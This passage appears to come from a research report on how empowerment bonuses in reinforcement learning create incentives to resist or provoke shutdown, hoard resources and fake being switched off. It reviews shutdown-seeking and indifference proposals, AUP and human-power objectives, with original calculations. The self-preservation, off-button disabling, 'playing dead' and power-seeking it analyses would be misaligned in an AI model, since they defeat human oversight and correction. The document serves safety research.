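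The right shutdown reward depends on the robot's situation. While it is still needed at the door, the robot receives about 1.16 per step, or 116 in total, of which 100 is task reward and about 16 is bonus. A shutdown reward of 16 would cancel the incentive to avoid shutdown that the bonus added, but leave the ordinary instrumental incentive to finish the job. A shutdown reward of 116 would cancel both. If the designers leave it at 116 after the job is over, the robot can get 116 by getting itself shut down or 20 by idling, so it has a strong reason to provoke the person into pressing the button.

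Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this in a simple model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some reward to make the press less likely. If it is too high, the agent will give up some reward to make the press more likely. It could, for example, deliberately do harm so that its programmers want to stop it. In this model, they remove both incentives by setting the reward for shutting down equal to the most the agent could have earned if nobody had pressed the button.

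Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, develop a family of methods meant to let rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change how likely the event is. They say the methods work even when people don't fully understand what the agent's reward implies. That would help here, because few designers could calculate by hand how much control a complicated agent would lose if shut down.

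However, Carey shows that matching the reward for shutting down to the reward for continuing can still leave the agent a reason to avoid the button. In his example, an agent that reaches the button receives as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. The agent goes to the button and obeys if going around it would yield slightly less reward, but goes around if that would yield slightly more, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts. Carey concludes that the scheme is brittle.

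An empowerment bonus automatically provides such a gain. At the panel, with p = 0.25 and β = 0.1, suppose each shutdown gives the robot a reward equal to what it would have earned by continuing with the button in place. The robot then loses nothing by being switched off, but its empowerment is still only 3 bits while the button works. Keeping the button is worth 30 in total and disabling it is worth 40, so the robot will disable it even if doing so reduces its reward by 1.

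Effective disbelief, another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's aims, makes an agent behave as if a particular event could never happen. Designers could apply it here by calculating empowerment as though nobody could press the button. The robot would then score 4 bits whether or not the button works, so disabling the button would not raise its score. The designers would need to do this as well as provide compensation. Potential-based shaping adds a bonus without changing the optimal policies, so the bonus would not create a reason to avoid shutdown in the first place.

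### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. People keep it from reaching that goal until it has done useful work. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe and open the safe in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so the button also serves as a tripwire.

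An empowerment bonus conflicts with this plan because it rewards the agent for something other than shutting down. If designers add the rewards together, the shutdown reward has to exceed the total the robot could get by staying on. At β = 0.1, that total is 20 on the open floor, 40 at the panel and 116 at the door. A shutdown reward above 116 is enough in all three places, but the robot then shuts down as soon as it can and does no work. In Carey's version of this case, an agent with a large shutdown reward also switches itself off, even when its other goals are correct. Goldstein and Robinson need the safe for this reason.

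Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, ranks the goals instead of adding them, so the agent pursues its task only if it can't achieve shutdown. An empowerment bonus could then be part of the task goal without ever outweighing the shutdown goal. But while the agent can't reach the shutdown button, the bonus would reward it for gaining control. Conitzer warns that a shutdown-seeking agent may accumulate power as long as it can't switch itself off, so any dangerous ability has to give it a quick way to reach the button.

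In his informal proof that this would work, he assumes that designers will anticipate every dangerous ability and will test a system that can reach the button before they build a dangerous one. He also assumes that the agent will then press the button at once and that people will stop building stronger systems when it does. He calls these assumptions "rather strong".

Soares and colleagues' worry about provocation applies here too, since an agent that wants to be shut down may manipulate people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a safe way to fail, because people can switch the agent off and redesign its surroundings. Their reply seems fair if the worst the agent can do is annoy people, but less so if it could do serious damage before anyone reacts.

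### Shutdowns that can be reversed

If people will switch the robot back on, it has less to lose. A pause of n steps, after which it regains the same control, costs it

βE(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

At β = 0.1, a five-step pause would reduce the agent's return by 0.98, just under the 1 it would lose by resisting, so it complies. A six-step pause would reduce its return by 1.17, so it resists. An agent that would resist permanent shutdown may therefore accept short pauses for inspection, provided it expects people to restart it and restore its control. If people plan to remove the panel during the pause, even a one-step pause could permanently reduce its empowerment by 2 bits.

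Other intrinsic rewards may give agents a reason to avoid a restart itself. Conitzer cites experiments in which death in a game only sent curiosity-driven agents back to the start, but they avoided it because the start had become too familiar. An empowerment bonus rewards having options rather than novelty, so it would give the robot a reason to avoid a restart only if the starting point offered fewer options.

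Reversible shutdown creates a different problem if the agent controls the reversal. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes agents "playing dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that they can escape. It shows that adding such a state, however small the change to the environment, can turn an agent that reliably shuts down into one that doesn't. An empowerment bonus directly rewards this imitation. A robot in standby that can either sleep or wake has two possible outcomes, so it earns β per step for 1 bit of control while looking switched off, and it can return to the floor when nobody is watching. Goldstein and Robinson raise a related concern that agents seeking temporary shutdown may first set up defences so that nobody can disable them permanently.

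## When the bonus rewards gathering resources

An agent that stays on to collect an empowerment bonus can collect more of it by acquiring things that increase its control. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues give no extended argument for their conjecture about agents accumulating resources, but for an agent with the bonus, we can calculate what a given resource is worth. (The robot calculations below are again original, not published results.)

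### Which resources count

Some resources raise empowerment by making new outcomes reachable, as the control panel's dial does, and others by making existing outcomes more reliable. On the slippery floor, tyres that raised the chance of each move going the intended way from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase empowerment at the centre from 0.64 to 1.37 bits, even though the robot couldn't reach any new cells. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulated ring-shaped world, where empowerment rose steadily with a skill that reduced slipping.

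Access can also count as a resource. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner tested an agent that had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could administer a shopping site. Its estimated empowerment rose sharply when it typed valid credentials, but not when it typed invalid ones. An empowerment bonus would reward such an agent for logging in even if its task didn't require it.

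Gathering more of a resource doesn't always increase empowerment. Suppose each move uses one unit of charge and the robot looks two moves ahead. With one unit at the centre of the plain floor, it can reach four cells, which is 2 bits. With two units, it can reach nine cells, or 3.17 bits. A third unit adds nothing because the robot can't use it within two moves.

The robot still has a reason to collect the third unit, because the optimal policy also depends on the bonuses from later steps, when the battery would otherwise be empty. With a one-step lookahead and 2 bits per step, enough charge for 10 steps is worth about 19β, enough for 100 steps about 127β, and an endless supply 200β. So the lookahead limits how much charge raises empowerment now, and the discount factor limits how much is worth storing. Belikov similarly expects an empowerment-seeking agent to develop a drive to avoid low-energy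 states.

A resource that the agent can observe but not affect adds nothing to the bonus. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a box that a robot can see but can't move. Knowing the robot's actions doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the box's position.

The bonus can also reward gathering resources that have no use. Tarsney admits that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to assume that money, energy or compute helps with every possible end. The bonus doesn't depend on that assumption, because it rewards any outcome the agent can select. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that a person's measured empowerment can be higher with wide influence over things irrelevant to every goal than with an interface that lets them attain every goal. An agent with the bonus could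 therefore spend its time gaining control over things that nobody needs.

### How far the logarithm limits hoarding

Each doubling of the number of reachable outcomes adds one bit, so each further bit takes more new outcomes than the last. The panel's dial gains one bit by going from four settings to eight, but once it has 512 settings, it needs another 512 to gain the next bit. When the agent can already reach a large number of outcomes, N, one more adds only about 1.44/N bits.

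But the bonus pays out at every step and never runs out. At γ = 0.99, a permanent extra bit is worth 100β, so one more outcome is worth about 144β/N. If each new outcome costs the agent c units of reward, the optimal policy stops acquiring them at about

N = β / [c(1 − γ) ln 2]

With β = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the agent stops at about 1,440 outcomes. Halving c doubles that number, and raising γ to 0.999 multiplies it by ten. If c is zero, the agent never has a reason to stop. The logarithm therefore limits hoarding when c is positive, but the limit doesn't depend on how much the task needs.

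The limit is weaker still if the agent can use its resources together. If the robot can set ten two-way switches at once, it has 1,024 possible combinations, or 10 bits, and each further switch adds one bit. If it can flip at most one switch per step, the same ten switches give it only eleven outcomes with a one-step lookahead, or 3.46 bits.

In the game Crafter, Ji and colleagues' agent gathered many different materials and used a crafting table to make tools. With these supplies, it went on to build houses, mine and craft more tools. Gathering a variety of materials fits how empowerment is calculated, since a new material can make new combinations possible while a duplicate may not. But the agent had no assigned task, so the experiment can't show how much task reward it would have given up for these materials.

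### A detour before the task

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for a task that takes ten steps. A tool off the route would double the number of outcomes the robot can reach, but fetching it adds five steps. The tool doesn't help with the task, so without the bonus the robot has no reason to fetch it.

At γ = 0.99, the detour reduces the discounted value of the task from 0.99¹⁰ to 0.99¹⁵, a loss of about 0.044. If the robot keeps running afterwards, it earns an extra β per step from the fifth step onwards, which is worth

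0.99⁵β/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 95β

The detour therefore increases the robot's total reward once β exceeds 0.044/95, or about 0.0005. This threshold is a tenth of the weight at which the idle robot began to resist shutdown, because a five-step delay reduces the reward by much less than the penalty of 1 for resisting. At β = 0.1, the robot would make the same detour to gain less than a hundredth of a bit of empowerment, or about 0.3 per cent more outcomes.

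All this assumes that the robot must fetch the tool before the task or not at all. If the tool will still be there afterwards, and just as close, doing the task first delays the extra bit by only ten steps. This delay reduces the bonus by 9.1β, so the robot fetches the tool first only if β is above about 0.0049. At any smaller positive β, it does the task on time and fetches the tool afterwards, since it then has no task reward left to lose.

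When β is above 0.0049, a supply of further tools can delay the task much longer. If another five-step detour always offers another doubling, gathering is always the better choice and the optimal policy never starts the task. If the robot instead gathers at a fixed rate, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and these diminishing returns eventually lead it to start the task. Suppose the doublings take 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, and each adds one bit of empowerment when it is complete. At β = 0.1, the robot completes the first four before it turns to the task. Those four take 75 steps, compared with ten for the task itself, and the delay reduces the task's discounted value from 0.90 to 0.43.

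### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, by Salge, Glackin and Polani, provides the best evidence that empowerment alone can lead an agent to use materials. In this study, agents saved themselves from spreading lava. Each agent could carry one block of earth and had twelve possible actions, such as moving, taking a block and placing one. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random action sequences and counting the different locations where they ended.

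One experiment put three kinds of body into identical worlds, three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lower five levels. Each agent acted for 1,000 turns:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug out earth and built staircases to the upper levels.
- A flying agent dug out blocks and destroyed them, because they only got in its way.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually left the earth alone, because it could not have climbed out of a hole.

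One body could build with the same earth that blocked another, so we can't tell what an agent will gather without knowing what it can do with the material. The rebuilding also affected what other agents could have done there. The researchers calculated that a different body in the climber's place would usually have had less empowerment than the climber, though a second climber could have used the staircase. No agent was competing with anyone, so any loss to other bodies was a side effect.

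In another experiment, a stream of lava cut agents off from most of their world. Nearly all of them quickly picked up a block of earth, placed it over the stream and crossed. They chose one action at a time, without planning to build a bridge. Picking up the block increased the number of places they could reach, and placing it over the lava increased it again.

These agents could carry only one block, so they couldn't hoard them. Holding a block raised their score only if it helped them reach more locations. The experiments therefore support the claim that empowerment rewards useful materials, but they don't test whether an agent accumulates far more than it needs.

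They also don't show the effect of changing the lookahead, which stayed at fifteen throughout. In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a similar world, on a small platform connected by a ready-made bridge to a much larger area. They judged a ten-step lookahead long enough to make crossing the best choice. With a lookahead of two, the larger area would have been out of range and the agent would have had no such reason to cross.

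A long enough lookahead didn't guarantee that the agent noticed the opportunity, because crossing took a specific sequence of four moves and there were almost 62 billion possible ten-step sequences. The agent headed for the bridge in 2% of runs with the random sampling from the 2014 study, and in 52% with the best of the new search methods. Better search can therefore make an agent more likely to seek resources even if its reward stays the same.

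### Other agents as noise

People and other machines can lower an agent's empowerment by making the results of its actions harder to predict. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, simulated two round agents moving on a flat surface. The first agent's four-step empowerment dropped substantially where it might collide with a second agent that turned at random, but much less where the second agent moved in a straight line or was fixed in place.

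When the first agent then steered by empowerment, it mostly avoided the random agent but often ran into the predictable one. It was protecting its own control, so the other agent was safer if it was hard to predict. Salge and colleagues point out that the result depends on the model's physics. The agents only bounced off each other, but if collisions broke their motors, an agent seeking empowerment would avoid every collision.

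They also speculate that over a longer horizon, an agent might do better to interact with unpredictable agents and learn how they behave. Suppose that at each step a person has a 40% chance of pushing the robot into a random neighbouring cell, whatever move it chose. At the centre of the plain floor, this reduces the robot's empowerment from 2 bits to 0.64. If the robot learns to foresee each push, it has 2 bits on steps without a push and 0 on steps with one, an average of 1.2. But getting out of the person's reach or restraining them would restore all 2 bits, so the robot would gain more empowerment from either than from predicting the pushes.

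A robot can usually move away from a person more easily than it can restrain them, but not if the person is standing at the control panel and avoiding them would mean giving up 4 bits of empowerment. Belikov hopes that rivals will force a stuck agent to move, but he also says the agent might defend its place instead.

Predicting the other person's behaviour is enough to give the robot full empowerment, however, when that behaviour doesn't override the robot's choice. If the person always pushes the robot one cell to the left after it moves, its four moves from the centre still lead to four different cells. Once the robot expects the push, it has its full 2 bits and nothing to gain by stopping the person.

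### When cooperation adds control

Other agents can also increase an agent's control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes earlier simulations of agents whose sensors measured how many others were nearby. The agents clustered because an isolated agent couldn't change its reading.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) added empowerment to the task reward with a weight of 1. One of their bonuses measured joint empowerment, the control that all the agents' actions together have over the next state. In one task, three agents each had to reach a different landmark without colliding. Compared with MADDPG, a standard method for training agents together, the bonus cut collisions from 53.3% to 13.3% and raised the success rate from 80.5%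 to 95.9%. In a driving simulation with three cars, it cut collisions at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%, and cars gave way to others.

Another of their bonuses rewarded an agent for being responsive to a partner. A listener had to reach a landmark by following messages from a speaker who could see obstacles that the listener couldn't. In the harder version of the task, the listener reached the landmark in 61.1% of episodes with the bonus, compared with 40.5% without it.

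These results show that an empowerment bonus can improve cooperation, but neither bonus rewarded an agent solely for its own control. The agents also shared a task reward and were tested with the same partners they had trained with. Van der Heiden and colleagues note that in competitive settings, designers could instead train agents to minimise their opponents' empowerment.

An agent rewarded only for its own control benefits from other people to the extent that they obey it. Suppose the robot can add one of two signals to each move, and a person nearby responds by opening or closing a gate. If the person always follows the signal, the robot's empowerment at the centre rises from 2 bits to 3. If they follow it 90% of the time, it rises to 2.53 bits, and if they ignore the signal and decide for themselves, it stays at 2. The bonus would reward the robot for making the person more obedient,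 whether or not the person wanted the gate open.

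## Irreversible actions and whose options the bonus protects

An irreversible action can leave an agent with fewer options for the rest of its run. A robot that drives down a stairwell it can't climb, for example, can reach far fewer places afterwards. An agent with an empowerment bonus receives less reward after such a mistake, so some researchers recommend the bonus as a safety measure.

An action that permanently lowers the agent's empowerment by ΔE bits reduces its total discounted bonus by βΔE/(1 − γ), or 10 per lost bit at β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. (This and the other calculations with the robot are original to this report.) The designers don't have to list every stairwell, because going down any of them lowers the robot's empowerment.

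*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of a cliff. An agent seeking empowerment may prefer to stand where it could jump, since jumping adds an outcome. But it won't jump if the fall would break it or force it into a long climb back. If its movements are noisy, it also keeps slightly away from the edge. This behavior depends on the agent correctly predicting what happens when it steps off.

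### The double tunnel

Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) ran the most direct test of this idea with a mixed reward, in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*. Their simulated agent was a ball of radius 1 in a 20×20 box. A thick wall with two tunnels through it divided the box into top and bottom halves. The middle tunnel was narrower but closer to the goal, and the right one was wider but meant a longer trip.

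At each step, the agent could move up to 0.5 units in each direction. Its reward was 1 at the goal plus β times its empowerment, which Zhao and colleagues estimated from images with a lookahead of five steps. Empowerment was low in the narrow tunnel because the agent often bumped into the walls and couldn't get out from the middle within five steps.

The agent trained for one million steps with γ = 0.95. As β increased, it chose the wider tunnel more often and took longer to reach the goal.

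The result shows that the bonus can make an agent take a detour through open space. But the evidence is drawings of the agent's routes, without accident rates. Nothing in the narrow tunnel could do lasting harm. If the agent hit a wall, the simulation moved it back to the nearest free position, and each episode ended only when the agent reached the goal or used up its 200 steps. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the bonus prevents irreversible mistakes.

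The incentive to stall may also partly explain the longer trips, since reaching the goal ended the episode and the bonuses. If the bonus had been a constant 0.04 per step, the agent would have gained only 0.2 overall by finishing, so each step of delay would have lost it a fifth as much as it did without the bonus.

Physical robots can show the same preference for open space. Salge and Polani describe a 2013 experiment in which a robot followed a person around a room while trying to maintain its empowerment. It kept away from obstacles and avoided a narrow passage between it and the person. They also describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game that didn't follow the player through a narrow corridor when its own empowerment was its only motive. A preference that looks prudent in one setting can therefore interfere with the task in another.

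### Filters and multiplied rewards

Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes using empowerment as a runtime safety filter for robots. The agent would receive a penalty for moving into states where it has little control and from which it is unlikely to recover. Rifel plans to start with a simulated pendulum and then move to a robot that picks up and places objects in a workspace with no-go zones. The tests would count collisions, retreats from low-control states and successful placements at different weights. The proposal reports no findings, but Rifel expects higher weights to make learning safer and slower, and suggests relaxing the penalty once the robot has learned basic safe skills.

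*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors the agent and changes its action when necessary. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action would immediately take the agent out of the set of states where it can remain safe. A penalty isn't a filter in this strict sense, because the agent can still take a dangerous action if it expects the reward to outweigh the penalty.

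A true filter based on empowerment would avoid some of the bonus's side effects. Suppose it blocks any move that would leave the robot with less than 1 bit of empowerment. The robot earns nothing for control above that minimum, so the filter gives it no reason to stand at the control panel or hoard tools. But the off state has 0 bits, so the filter would also stop the robot from switching itself off when ordered, unless the designers exempted that state.

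*C-STEP* multiplies the task reward by an empowerment measure instead of adding the two. In the simplest version, R × E, the robot earns nothing at the panel because its task reward there is zero. An idle robot also gains nothing by resisting shutdown. But while the robot is still needed at the door, staying on is worth 158 in total instead of 100, so multiplying strengthens the ordinary instrumental incentive to stay on.

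### A vase, a lock and an off switch

A bonus based on the agent's own empowerment penalises lost control, and an irreversible action doesn't always reduce the agent's control.

Suppose a vase stands in the cell to the right of the centre of the robot's floor, and the robot will break it by driving through that cell. If the designers count only the robot's position as an outcome, breaking the vase does not reduce its empowerment. If they also count whether the vase is intact, a robot at the centre with a lookahead of two has twelve possible outcomes before the vase breaks and nine afterwards, so breaking it lowers the robot's empowerment there from 3.58 bits to 3.17.

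Even in this case, the intact vase adds to the robot's empowerment only because the robot could still break it. From the door in the corner, the robot can't reach the vase within two moves, so its empowerment there is the same whether the vase is whole or broken. If the robot never needs to go near the vase again, the bonus gives it almost no reason to be careful.

An irreversible action can also increase the agent's control. Suppose the robot has finished its watch and is standing at the panel, but people keep coming in and resetting the dial. If the robot can lock the door permanently, it regains the 2 bits it lost to the resets, which are worth 20 in total at β = 0.1. The people outside permanently lose access to the room, but the robot's reward doesn't include their loss. Similarly, the agents that rebuilt their surroundings salvaged building materials without taking into account what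 other bodies could do there.

A lock that only the robot can open could increase the robot's empowerment bonus even more. When the robot is close enough to use the lock, "locked" and "unlocked" count as different outcomes, so the robot has an extra option. Locking it would be irreversible for the people, although the robot could undo it.

Shutdown, by contrast, removes all of the robot's control. At β = 0.1, a robot on the open floor that falls into a pit and goes from 2 bits of empowerment to 1 reduces its total bonus by 10, while permanent shutdown reduces it by 20. Empowerment can't fall below zero, so no other dead end can be worse under the bonus. The bonus is also the same for a robot wrecked by a fall down a stairwell and one that a person has deliberately switched off.

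### Why caution and shutdown avoidance go together

The same term, βΔE/(1 − γ), makes the robot avoid both pits and shutdown. Raising β to make the robot more careful therefore also gives it more reason to resist being switched off.

A range of weights can still produce caution without resistance. Suppose an idle robot could earn an extra 0.1 by taking a shortcut that ends in a pit where it has no control. It avoids the shortcut if β is above 0.0005. With a resistance penalty of 1, it resists shutdown only if β is above the threshold β* of 0.005. Between these two weights, it avoids the pit and accepts shutdown.

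If the shortcut earns 2 instead, the robot avoids it only when β is above 0.01, and at those values it already resists shutdown. For pits that take away all control, the safe range exists only if the shortcut earns less than the penalty for resisting. If resisting carries no penalty, there is no safe range.

Salge and Polani illustrated the conflict with a simulated robot. To protect people, a safety mechanism turned the robot off whenever it came within a fixed distance of someone. The robot's empowerment fell to zero inside that distance, so a robot that moved towards higher empowerment would keep away from people. The simulation calculated only the empowerment at each position, so it doesn't show what a trained robot would do.

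The game companion had a similar problem. The player could shoot it, and it assumed the player was equally likely to take any available action, so it avoided standing in the player's line of fire. The researchers reduced this avoidance by having the companion assume the player would never kill it.

Designers could make a robot assume that people will never switch it off, much as effective disbelief does. The robot would then have less reason to avoid people, but it would also take no precautions against someone switching it off by accident.

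### Penalising gains as well as losses

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is an alternative that doesn't reward the agent for gaining control. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents it as a way to limit an agent's impact on the world even if nobody has fully solved the problem of aligning its goals with ours. In its basic form, the agent receives

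R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

The average is over a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the agent doesn't pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected discounted total reward the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a now. Qᵢ(s, wait) is the same total if it does nothing for one step first. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty.

The vertical bars take the absolute value, so the agent is penalized for becoming either more or less able to reach a goal. Turner reports that AUP led to conservative behaviour that preserved options, both in toy gridworlds and in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules.

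AUP can protect the vase when the bonus doesn't. Suppose one of ten auxiliary goals gives a reward of 1 for each step the vase stays intact. At γ = 0.99, breaking the vase reduces that goal's maximum discounted return from 100 to 0, so the penalty is 10λ. The penalty is the same if the robot spends the rest of its time at the door. But if no auxiliary goal depends on the vase's condition, the penalty may be zero.

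AUP can also discourage resistance to shutdown. Suppose a person is about to press the off button and the robot has one last chance to disable it. If the robot waits, it can get nothing from an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 per step. If it disables the button, it can get about 100. AUP therefore penalizes disabling the button by about 100λ, whereas an empowerment bonus would reward it.

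This penalty still has to outweigh the task reward. A robot needed at the door would earn about 100 by staying on, so it accepts shutdown only if λ is above about 1.

The penalty also depends on when the robot disables the button. If the person won't press it for another ten steps, the robot can wait one step and still disable it afterwards. It could then attain almost as much by waiting as by disabling the button now, so disabling it now carries almost no penalty. A robot that plans ahead could avoid most of the penalty by acting early. The designers could reduce this problem by comparing each action with a longer period of waiting.

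AUP also shares a limitation with the empowerment bonus. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that AUP measures lost options from the agent's perspective instead of measuring what people can do. AUP does not penalize a robot for locking people out of a room that has no bearing on the robot's own auxiliary goals.

### Rewarding people's control

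Salge and Polani suggest using three kinds of empowerment to approximate Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority:

- Human empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what that person later senses. It is meant to encourage the robot to protect people.
- Transfer empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what the robot senses. It is meant to keep the robot responsive.
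- Robot empowerment is the usual measure of the robot's own control and is meant to encourage self-preservation.

In one simulation, a laser blocked a person's path but couldn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in front of the laser so that they could get past. If the person was too far from the laser to pass it, blocking it made no difference to their empowerment. Rewarding human empowerment would also discourage the robot from locking people out, because doing so reduces the number of places they can reach.

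The simulation with the safety mechanism shows how two of these measures can conflict over shutdown. Transfer empowerment was slightly higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because at that distance the person could stop the robot by moving towards it or leave it running by moving away. The robot's own empowerment began to fall in the same area. Salge and Polani explain that if one agent fully controls something, such as the robot's position, the other can't also control it.

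But transfer empowerment rewards the robot for being easy to stop, not for stopping. Once a person has switched the robot off permanently, nothing they do can change its behaviour, so transfer empowerment falls to zero too. A robot that maximised transfer empowerment would stay where people could switch it off, but would still lose reward if they did.

The proposal's main weakness is that the robot must recognise people, predict what they can sense and do, and have a suitable lookahead. Salge and Polani note that a robot might stop a bullet or prevent a fall but miss harm that develops slowly, unless the designers extend its lookahead enormously. They present their simulations as proofs of principle and don't claim that the three measures are enough for ethical behaviour.

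### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace the channel-capacity definition with one based on goals. They give the robot no task reward. For a single person, they define power as

log₂ Σ V(g)²

where V(g) is the probability that the person reaches goal g, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. The robot never guesses which goal the person actually has. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options, so someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of possible results, has 0 bits.

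The robot also has a model of how people make mistakes, follow habits and respond to one another. It tries to increase everyone's power over time, with extra weight on people who have little. In the 2025 version, gains to several people can justify taking away someone's last choice between two options (1 bit), but no gain to a single other person can. For example, with three people who have 1 bit each, the robot would take away one person's bit if it could raise each of the other two above 2 bits.

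Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging evidence that a robot can help without knowing what someone wants, but the test involved one simulated person and no off switch.

In a separate analysis of shutdown, a robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It generally keeps the pause button working, because pausing gives people another option. But it usually disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose the robot's help if they pressed it. If the robot considers itself very useful, it may disable the pause button as well.

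A robot that seeks power only for people can still resist shutdown, because it can't help them once it is off. The size of this incentive depends on how useful the robot believes it is. An empowerment bonus also makes a robot avoid shutdown, but because it would lose its own control.

### When the robot allows a pause

The 2026 paper works out the button example in more detail. Suppose a person pauses the robot with probability p at each step and has d fewer bits of power while it is paused. Heitzig and Potham find that, when the person has a lot of power either way, the robot keeps the pause button working approximately if

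pγd < 1

A working button gives the person one extra bit, but they lose d bits when they use it. In the paper's numerical simulation, with γ = 0.99 and d = 10, the limit is about p = 1/11. The robot is therefore most likely to disable the button when people often want to use it.

That limit appears to be too high. The proof raises the number of bits to a power, although the objective defined earlier in the paper puts the bits in an exponent. If we redo the calculation with the exponent, and set both of the paper's inequality parameters to 1, the condition becomes

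pγ(2ᵈ − 1) < 1

For d = 10, p now has to be below about 0.001. The robot still allows pausing if people rarely use the button or lose little while the robot is off, but a very helpful robot tolerates far fewer pauses than one would expect from the published figure.

More reassuringly, Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command. In their example, the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, can also make a mistake when confirming it, and has a discount factor of 0.99. The robot asks once, which raises the discounted probability that the person gets what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly because of the extra delay. A robot maximising the person's channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because that measure ignores human mistakes.

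The main weakness of both versions is that the robot relies on its own model of people and of its usefulness to them. Heitzig and Potham warn that an inaccurate but convenient model could lead to "wishful thinking", and call for independent testing of the whole approach. They also acknowledge that the robot might manipulate what people believe about one another if false beliefs helped those people reach their goals.

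They also suggest using the measure to limit an agent that assists a particular person. The agent could take an action only if it expected that people's total power would not fall in the long run. This rule would prevent the agent from endlessly seeking more power for people, but could still forbid it to accept shutdown if it expected people to lose power without its help.

Another proposed safeguard is to make the robot assume that it may break down or become corrupted. The chance of a breakdown would give it a reason not to let people become too dependent on it. The chance of corruption could give it a reason to keep the destroy button working, since a corrupted robot might reduce people's power if they couldn't stop it. The published analysis of the button leaves out corruption and assumes that an active robot always helps.

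## How the weight and the time horizon change the incentives

Raising β from zero changes the exchange rate between task reward and control smoothly, but the robot's behaviour switches at particular weights, and these are far apart. With γ = 0.99, the robot makes a five-step detour for a tool once β passes about 0.0005, and it resists shutdown after its job at 0.005. It doesn't abandon the door for the control panel until about 0.41, when 4β per step at the panel overtakes 1 + 1.58β at the door. (The robot calculations in this section are again original, not published results.)

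If designers raise β until the robot starts to neglect the door, then halve it as a precaution, β is still about forty times the weight at which the robot starts to resist shutdown.

### What happened when researchers changed the mix

Leibfried and colleagues tested several mixes of empowerment and task reward on a 16 × 16 grid, from empowerment alone to task reward alone. The agent could stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and it earned 2 for reaching a goal in the lower left. They calculated the optimal value of every cell for each mix, with γ = 0.95. They used the version of the empowerment bonus that rewards the information in the policy's own actions.

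With empowerment alone, the most valuable cells were in the upper right, where the agent could reach many others. Cells near corners and dead ends had low values. As the weight on the task reward increased, the high values moved towards the goal.

In a second grid, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the goal got a low value when empowerment was the only reward. This is the closest published result to the stalling calculation, since finishing the task counts as a loss of control. The goal's value was low even with a discount factor of 0.6, at which a reward ten steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value. But Leibfried and colleagues only mapped the values, and didn't report whether an agent with a mixed reward would delay reaching the goal.

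They also trained robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, on tasks that ranged from balancing a pendulum to controlling a humanoid. They ran each method with ten random seeds and compared both versions of the bonus with three standard learning algorithms. Both versions improved early learning on the pendulum tasks. On the harder tasks, one version improved early learning with a four-legged robot, and the other did so with the humanoid and a hopping robot.

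The empowerment bonus gave no consistent gain by the end of training. The version that rewards the policy's own actions beat two of the standard algorithms on every task except the hopping robot, but it didn't always beat the third, soft actor-critic. Adding the other version to soft actor-critic didn't always help either. Leibfried and colleagues were not surprised, because a task may give high rewards where empowerment is low and low rewards where it is high, in which case the two signals partly conflict.

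These simulations provide little evidence about how β itself changes behaviour, because Leibfried and colleagues used the same mix throughout. After trial runs on two of the tasks, they multiplied the task reward by 10 and set β to 0.1. Only the ratio affects the optimal policy, so this is equivalent to setting β to 0.01 with an unscaled task reward. They also used natural logarithms, so the weight is about 0.007 per bit. Its closeness to the robot's shutdown threshold of 0.005 isn't meaningful, because a unit of reward for walking isn't comparable to a unit of reward for watching a door.

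### Is a small weight safe?

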